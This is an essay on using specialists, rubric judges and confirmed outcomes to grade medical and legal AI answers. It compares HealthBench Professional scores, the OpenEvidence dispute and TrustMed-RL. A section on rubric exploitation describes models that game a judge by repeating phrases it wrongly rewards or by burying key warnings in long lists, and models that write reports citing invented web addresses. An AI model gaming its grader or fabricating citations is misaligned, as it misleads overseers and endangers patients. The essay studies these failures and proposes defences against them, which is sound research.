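A laboratory would normally do this only once, and the method beat random choice in just 53.8% of individual trials. Its average advantage probably comes from avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative set. It also relies on the assumption that a set typical of disagreements among AI models is typical of disagreements between the judge and people, which may not hold in narrow fields. The models may all share a dangerous mistake, so specialists should also choose some risky cases themselves, even though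 this makes the sample less representative. Developers can report the results for those cases separately.

### How a model can satisfy a rubric without improving

Even a judge that passes these tests can become less accurate once a model trains on its scores. Suppose the judge wrongly gives the 5 points for same-day advice to one in twenty answers that lack it. That error rate might be tolerable in a one-off test. But if the model writes 160 such answers during training, about eight get points they didn't earn, and training makes those eight more likely. If they share a feature, such as the phrase "seek prompt attention", the model uses it more often and the judge's error rate rises far above one in twenty.

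A model can also exploit a judge that makes no mistakes. It could meet the criterion by listing thirty possible warning signs and putting the curtain warning twenty-fourth, where a frightened patient may never reach it. Its answers could also get worse in ways the ophthalmologist never thought to write down, since the score wouldn't penalize this.

The specialist projects provide partial evidence that scores can improve without a matching improvement in quality. In the infertility study by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved the match with recorded decisions, yet doctors chose the earlier version's answers about twice as often as the later version's. Thomson's reports covered more rubric items, but their factual support did not improve. Neither case proves that the model exploited its reward, because both projects also changed other things. A direct test would have specialists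 compare answers from several points in training, without knowing which came later, to see whether they kept preferring later answers as the rubric score rose. The specialists should compare answers directly rather than score them with rubrics, because JudgmentBench's lawyers barely distinguished between levels of quality when they used rubrics.

Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote research reports without using their search tools. A typical report of this kind cited seven web addresses, all invented. The models did this before any training on rubrics, but a judge that merely looked for citations would have rewarded these reports.

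Their remedy was to check by program whether each cited authority exists in a database. Another score discourages a model from citing one easy source repeatedly:

citation diversity = number of different sources / sum of the square roots of the times each is cited

Four sources cited once each score 4/4, or 1, while one source cited four times scores 1/2. Other rewards in the Thomson project penalise irrelevant claims and unnecessary sentences. Such rewards would also penalise the list of thirty warning signs.

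These rewards need to be used together, because a model can exploit each one alone. Thomson's factuality score gives 1 point to a supported claim, 0.1 to one without a citation and 0 to one that a source contradicts, and averages the results. A report with one safe, supported claim scores 1, while a much more useful report with nine supported claims and one uncited claim scores 0.91. The score for covering the experts' rubric counteracts this by rewarding more complete reports.

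Combining criteria differently can limit trades like the one in answer C. For some tasks, Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which a very low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.8 but a geometric mean of 4.7. They also gave zero to any answer that wasn't the type of document requested.

Geng and colleagues went further by always ranking the answer with fewer safety violations higher, regardless of the answers' other merits. In training, each violation subtracts at least as many points as an answer can earn from everything else.

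A veto applies only to the errors on its list. Suppose the ophthalmologist lists "recommends eye drops" as a violation but forgets "suggests waiting several weeks". Answer C earns full marks on the other criteria but loses 1.2 for the violation, so it scores −0.2. Answer A, which could lead to the patient losing their sight, keeps its score of 0.11 and ranks higher. Specialists' time is therefore particularly valuable for deciding what belongs on the veto list, and getting a second opinion on that list would be a sensible use of another hour.

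Judges from different model families can catch some of each other's mistakes. Li and colleagues report that panels of judges were among the best performers, including a three-model panel that agreed with experts 90% of the time on lung cancer care. Specialists should still inspect the answers that score highest after each round of training, in case all the judges make the same mistake.

### The specialist-hours that remain

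A small rubric project might use specialists as follows. The quantities are assumptions, apart from the familiar five minutes per judgment.

| Task | Amount | Minutes each | Specialist-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct machine-drafted rubrics | 200 questions | 15 | 50 |
| Mark answers to test the judge | 200 answers | 5 | 17 |
| Inspect high-scoring answers during training | 300 answers | 5 | 25 |
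| Total for the first model | | | 92 |

For each new model, the laboratory would repeat the last two tasks but could keep the rubrics. Three generations would take about 175 hours, compared with about 650 for the earlier plan based on preference pairs. If each FOP expert worked 50 hours a year, the laboratory would need four experts instead of 13.

Nobody knows whether 200 questions would be enough, and the number needed surely varies between fields. The plan also gives each expert more influence, since four experts would each correct the rubrics for a quarter of the questions.

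## Whether models still need specialists to grade them

All these plans rely on specialists knowing better than the model what a good answer contains. But on one prominent test of clinical work, models now outscore physicians answering questions in their own specialty.

### Physicians and models on the same tasks

Soskin Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI released the test, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. Its 525 tasks are things clinicians ask a chatbot to do, such as working through a diagnosis, drafting a note or finding evidence. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, describes how physicians made the tasks. For each task, a physician held a conversation with a model and wrote criteria for a good reply, each worth between −10 and +10 points. Other physicians then reviewed the task and settled ambiguities. In about a third of the tasks, the physician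 was trying to make the model fail.

OpenAI also gave each task to a physician with relevant specialty training, who had unlimited time and the internet but no AI. GPT-5.4 graded all the answers. The physicians scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with medical search and templates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenMFM breaks the scores down by type of task.

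| Type of task | Tasks | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Physicians | GPT-5.4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultations about patient care | 256 | 51.0 | 42.7 | About 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 142 | 64.1 | 32.1 | 34.6 |
| Medical research | 78 | 67.0 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
| All tasks, including 49 others | 525 | 59.0 | 43.7 | 48.1 |

More than half of the lead over physicians comes from writing and documentation, which make up only 27% of the tasks. On those tasks, GPT-5.4 scored nearly 30 points higher inside the clinical product than on its own. The product probably didn't add enough medical knowledge to explain that, so much of the gap may come from what the documents included and how they were laid out. Physicians who had never seen the criteria could easily have lost points for the same reason. The lead in consultations, the tasks most like advising on sudden floaters, was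 8.3 points.

The lead also depended on difficulty. In ordinary use, ChatGPT for Clinicians beat physicians 69.0 to 55.7 on typical cases but only tied with them on difficult ones. The tie may overstate how well physicians compare with the model, because "difficult" meant difficult for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI deliberately over-represented such cases. The result might have been different on cases that physicians find hard.

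Newer models score higher without the clinical product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 63.4 for that model, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores deduct 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer as long as the median answer clinicians preferred on MedArena would lose about 7 points. Longer answers therefore can't easily explain the models' lead.

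Small score differences between models mean little, because the scores depend on how the test is run. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system that scored about 63 when GPT-5.4 graded it and 66 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. An earlier version gained about 6 points when it was given the whole conversation instead of only the last message.

HealthBench Professional is too small to show whether models have overtaken ophthalmologists. An early version of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 74.3 in nephrology and 24.3 in ophthalmology, so they added a separate component for eye questions. But the benchmark's 28 specialties average fewer than 19 tasks each, and their overall margin of error implies a standard error of about 12 points for a specialty of that size. Even if the system were equally good at all 28, chance would typically put nearly 50 points between its best and worst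 scores.

### What physicians' criteria measure

Physicians wrote the criteria, so the models scored higher by doing more of what physicians asked for. Physicians may still be able to grade the models, because it is easier to list what a reply should contain, with a model's attempt on the screen and colleagues checking the list, than to write a complete reply alone.

The physicians' score of 43.7 may also partly reflect disagreement with the criteria. A cardiologist who leaves out a test that another cardiologist's criteria require may have forgotten it, or may think it unnecessary. OpenAI could find out by showing the physicians the criteria they failed and asking which ones they agree with.

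Many of the criteria didn't depend on a specialist's private knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI research neglects treatment outcomes, compares 1,135 of the criteria with published guidelines. It sets aside 150 that weren't clinical and finds guideline support for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%, which it lowers to 86% to allow for errors. A model with access to the guidelines could probably have drafted most of those 881.

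A specialist would be more useful for the other 104 clinical criteria. The guideline contradicted 28 of them, didn't mention 67 and noted a lack of evidence or consensus on nine. Some of the 28 may be mistakes and others may reflect what physicians have learned since the guideline came out, and only someone who knows the field well could tell which are which.

### Recognising a better answer and missing a bad one

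People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. In Krause and colleagues' study, for example, retina specialists discussed some cases of disease that most of them had missed, and then accepted that the disease was there. A model that points to the right part of an image might help an ophthalmologist in the same way.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 3,500 responses. Physicians wrote answers to health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared their answers with models' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion and found that it missed fewer warning signs.

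This result could mean that physicians can recognise better answers than they can write, or that the panel overlooked errors in well-written answers. We can't tell which, because the panel's opinion was the only measure of quality. OpenAI was also testing its own product.

Exam questions avoid that problem because they have an answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares current models' scores with published scores for human experts. The best model beat the experts by 7.7 percentage points on questions from the US medical licensing exam and by a marginal 3.6 points on questions about research abstracts. It scored below the experts' 90% on a third set, MedMCQA. So whether an expert should overrule a model depends on the kind of question, even within medicine.

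A simple calculation shows how quickly this can change. Suppose an ophthalmologist and a model each decide whether a patient needs to be seen today. Assume the ophthalmologist is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent.

| Model's accuracy | Only the ophthalmologist is right | Only the model is right | Ophthalmologist's share of disagreements won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 18% of cases | 8% of cases | 69% |
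| 90% | 9% of cases | 9% of cases | 50% |
| 95% | 4.5% of cases | 9.5% of cases | 32% |

The ophthalmologist is equally skilled in every row. But once the model reaches 95% accuracy, training it on the ophthalmologist's corrections would teach it the wrong verdict in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, an example of the ceiling Silver and Sutton describe.

The calculation assumes that the ophthalmologist decides without seeing the model's reasons. Seeing good reasons could help the ophthalmologist correct a mistake, which would raise the ceiling, but persuasive bad reasons could lead them to abandon a correct judgment.

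A laboratory could measure both effects with old cases whose diagnosis a later test confirmed. Specialists would first diagnose each case themselves, then choose between a right and a wrong answer, both equally well argued. How often they switched to the right answer after a wrong diagnosis would measure how well they recognise what they couldn't work out alone. How often they switched to the wrong answer after a correct diagnosis would measure how easily a model can mislead them. At ten minutes a case, 300 cases would take 50 hours.

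### The dispute over clinical tools

In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools built for clinicians that draw on medical literature. The general-purpose models appeared to do better, which might make specialist effort seem unnecessary.

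*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed. The general models did better on MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, and on the original HealthBench. When peer reviewers objected that these models might have trained on the answers, the researchers added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. Three physicians from a panel of 12 judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models did better again.

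OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper. Its main technical objection was that the general models had already seen the test questions, a problem known as contamination. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes how the company typed common benchmark questions into other models to demonstrate this. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused the researchers' request for access to its system to build a competing product. UpToDate complained that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce it, and that the study lacked "a rigorous clinical reference standard". Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

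Contamination is a good objection to the benchmark results. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* adds that OpenAI, which makes one of the winning models, also created HealthBench. Neither point much weakens the evidence from the 100 new questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most convincing part of the study. But one of the experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought overall rankings would favour the general models because they write more fluently.

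Spichak reports that a later preprint reached the opposite result, with OpenEvidence first, and that the company helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians. This description fits *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which ranks OpenEvidence first. Differences in the questions, physicians and product versions could all have contributed to the reversal. Without a record of patient outcomes, there is no independent way to tell which physicians judged better.

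The dispute is weaker evidence about specialist feedback than it seems, because the general models also had plenty of feedback from physicians. OpenAI says that its network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 model responses. At five minutes each, those reviews would take about 58,000 hours, or as long as 21 InstructGPT-sized jobs. Physician feedback on that scale is strong evidence for the market view in medicine as a whole. But the network covers 26 specialties, with an average of only about ten physicians in each, and it may have nobody who treats FOP.

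### Training on confirmed diagnoses

A model can also learn to diagnose without being trained on anyone's preferences. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) turned published reports of rare-disease cases into simulated consultations. The model questions a simulated patient, chooses among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, sends images to one of eight specialist departments for interpretation, and searches the medical literature. After 20 to 30 decisions, it names a diagnosis or refers the case to a person.

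The reward depends on whether the diagnosis matches the published one and on how much of the imaging evidence the model obtained:

reward = correctness × (0.10 + 0.90 × √(specialist reports obtained / specialist reports available))

Suppose a case has four images with specialist reports. A fully correct diagnosis scores 0.10 if the model obtained none of the reports, 0.55 if it obtained one and 1 if it obtained all four, which discourages lucky guesses. A wrong diagnosis scores 0 however thorough the investigation, so the model can't score by ordering tests alone.

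Zhan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model on consultations that other AI models had written. They then ran 256 rounds of reinforcement learning with 144 consultations in each, or 36,864 in total. Specialists would have needed about 3,070 hours to judge them all, even at five minutes each.

On 2,500 test cases, the original Qwen model named the right diagnosis 16.3% of the time. Training it to imitate the AI-written consultations raised this to 24.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 37.1%. GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, reached 54.2% without this training. But the trained Qwen model was more thorough, obtaining an average of 73% of the available test findings, compared with 63% for GPT-5.

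The method still relied on specialists' earlier work. Physicians had diagnosed the patients and published the cases, and annotators had labelled more than 24,000 images. An AI judge, supported by medical databases, helped decide whether two names referred to the same disease. Both the cases and the searchable literature came from PubMed, so unless the researchers removed each case's own report, a search could sometimes have turned up the answer.

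The reward also had gaps. The environment sometimes returned an image of the wrong body part to test whether the model would detect the error. The model detected it 73% of the time before reinforcement learning and 53% afterwards. Zhan and colleagues suspect that their training signal for faulty images didn't distinguish well enough between kinds of fault. A radiologist reading a few dozen consultations might have spotted the decline early.

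Two senior physicians reviewed 200 test consultations that had ended in an accepted diagnosis. They gave 83% of them at least 4 out of 5 for basing the diagnosis on evidence, but only 67% got at least 4 on all three measures of reasoning. So in a third of these consultations, the physicians saw some weakness in the reasoning that the final diagnosis didn't reveal. They didn't review the consultations that failed, so the study can't show whether they would have recognised a wrong diagnosis that came with a convincing argument.

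### Where outcomes can replace opinion

TrustMed-RL had the advantage that each case came with an answer. Ophthalmology, rare-disease medicine and maritime law differ in how often that is true.

| Field | What can confirm an answer | Usual wait | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare genetic disease | A genetic test | Weeks | Unclear test results and how to care for the patient |
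| Eye disease | An examination, then the patient's later sight | Hours to months | How many unnecessary examinations to accept |
| Maritime law | A court judgment or arbitration award | Often years | Private awards, settlements and advice that prevented a dispute |

Among diagnoses, those of rare genetic diseases are the best candidates for grading without a specialist. Most patients with fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva (FOP) have the same change in a single gene, so a test can show whether a model was right to suspect it. In many other conditions, sequencing finds no cause or finds a variant that nobody has seen before, and a clinical geneticist has to judge what it means.

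Outcomes are much less useful for treating these patients. A model could learn from experience that injections into the muscle are dangerous in FOP only if some patients had them. There are also too few patients to learn about most treatments by trial and error, even harmless ones, so a model has to rely first on experts' written warnings.

When a patient sees sudden flashes and floaters, an eye examination shows whether the retina is torn. A laboratory working with eye clinics could collect thousands of such results without asking ophthalmologists for opinions. But the records would be incomplete, because a patient whom the chatbot told to wait may never come in, or may go to a different hospital with a detached retina. The laboratory would then miss the errors it most needs to know about.

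Complete records still wouldn't decide how cautious the chatbot should be. Suppose one in ten of these patients has a tear. The developers give the model 1 point for each tear that same-day advice catches, and subtract c for each examination that finds nothing. If the model sends everyone, its average reward is

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × c

This is positive when c is below about 0.11. With c at 0.05, the model learns to send everyone in, but at 0.20 it learns to send in only patients with additional signs that make a tear more likely. The model can learn from outcomes how common tears are, but someone has to choose c, and that choice is partly a value judgment.

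Maritime law has the fewest usable outcomes. Parties to shipping contracts often agree to arbitrate, commonly in London, where proceedings and awards are normally confidential. Many other disputes are settled privately. A model trained on published judgments would therefore learn mostly from the unusual cases that reached court. Insurers and law firms have better records, but their clients would have to agree to share them.

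Winning is also a poor measure of legal advice. A salvor with strong evidence may win despite bad advice, and a shipowner with a hopeless case is well served by settling it cheaply. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the owner had offered less.

Some parts of a maritime answer are easier to check because a program can confirm that a cited case exists and, usually, that a quoted clause matches the contract. Medicine has similar checks. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which an AI agent works through 100 cases in a simulated health-record system. Software verifies what the agent entered in the record, and rubrics cover its reasoning and documentation.

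### Tasks that would still need a specialist

For a common diagnosis with a reliable test, a laboratory has little reason to keep buying specialists' preferences. It also has little reason to pay them to copy criteria out of guidelines. They would still be needed for the following work:

- **Warnings about rare, serious harm.** FOP experts need to supply and check these, because waiting for outcomes would mean waiting for injuries.
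- **Results that don't settle the question.** A clinical geneticist has to interpret an uncertain variant, and an ophthalmologist may have to decide whether a later detachment was already under way when the patient asked for advice.
- **Advice with no visible outcome.** Maritime lawyers would have to judge settlement offers and contract clauses.
- **The reasoning behind successful answers.** Specialists should read a sample of answers that earned high rewards, as the physicians did for TrustMed-RL, and a sample of the failures too.

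Psychiatrists' work changes least, because their field has neither clear outcomes nor an agreed standard of good care.

When a model has a better record than the specialist on confirmed cases, the specialist should look for specific faults instead of choosing the better answer. An ophthalmologist who can't tell which of two diagnoses is right may still notice that one answer relies on a scan of the wrong eye.
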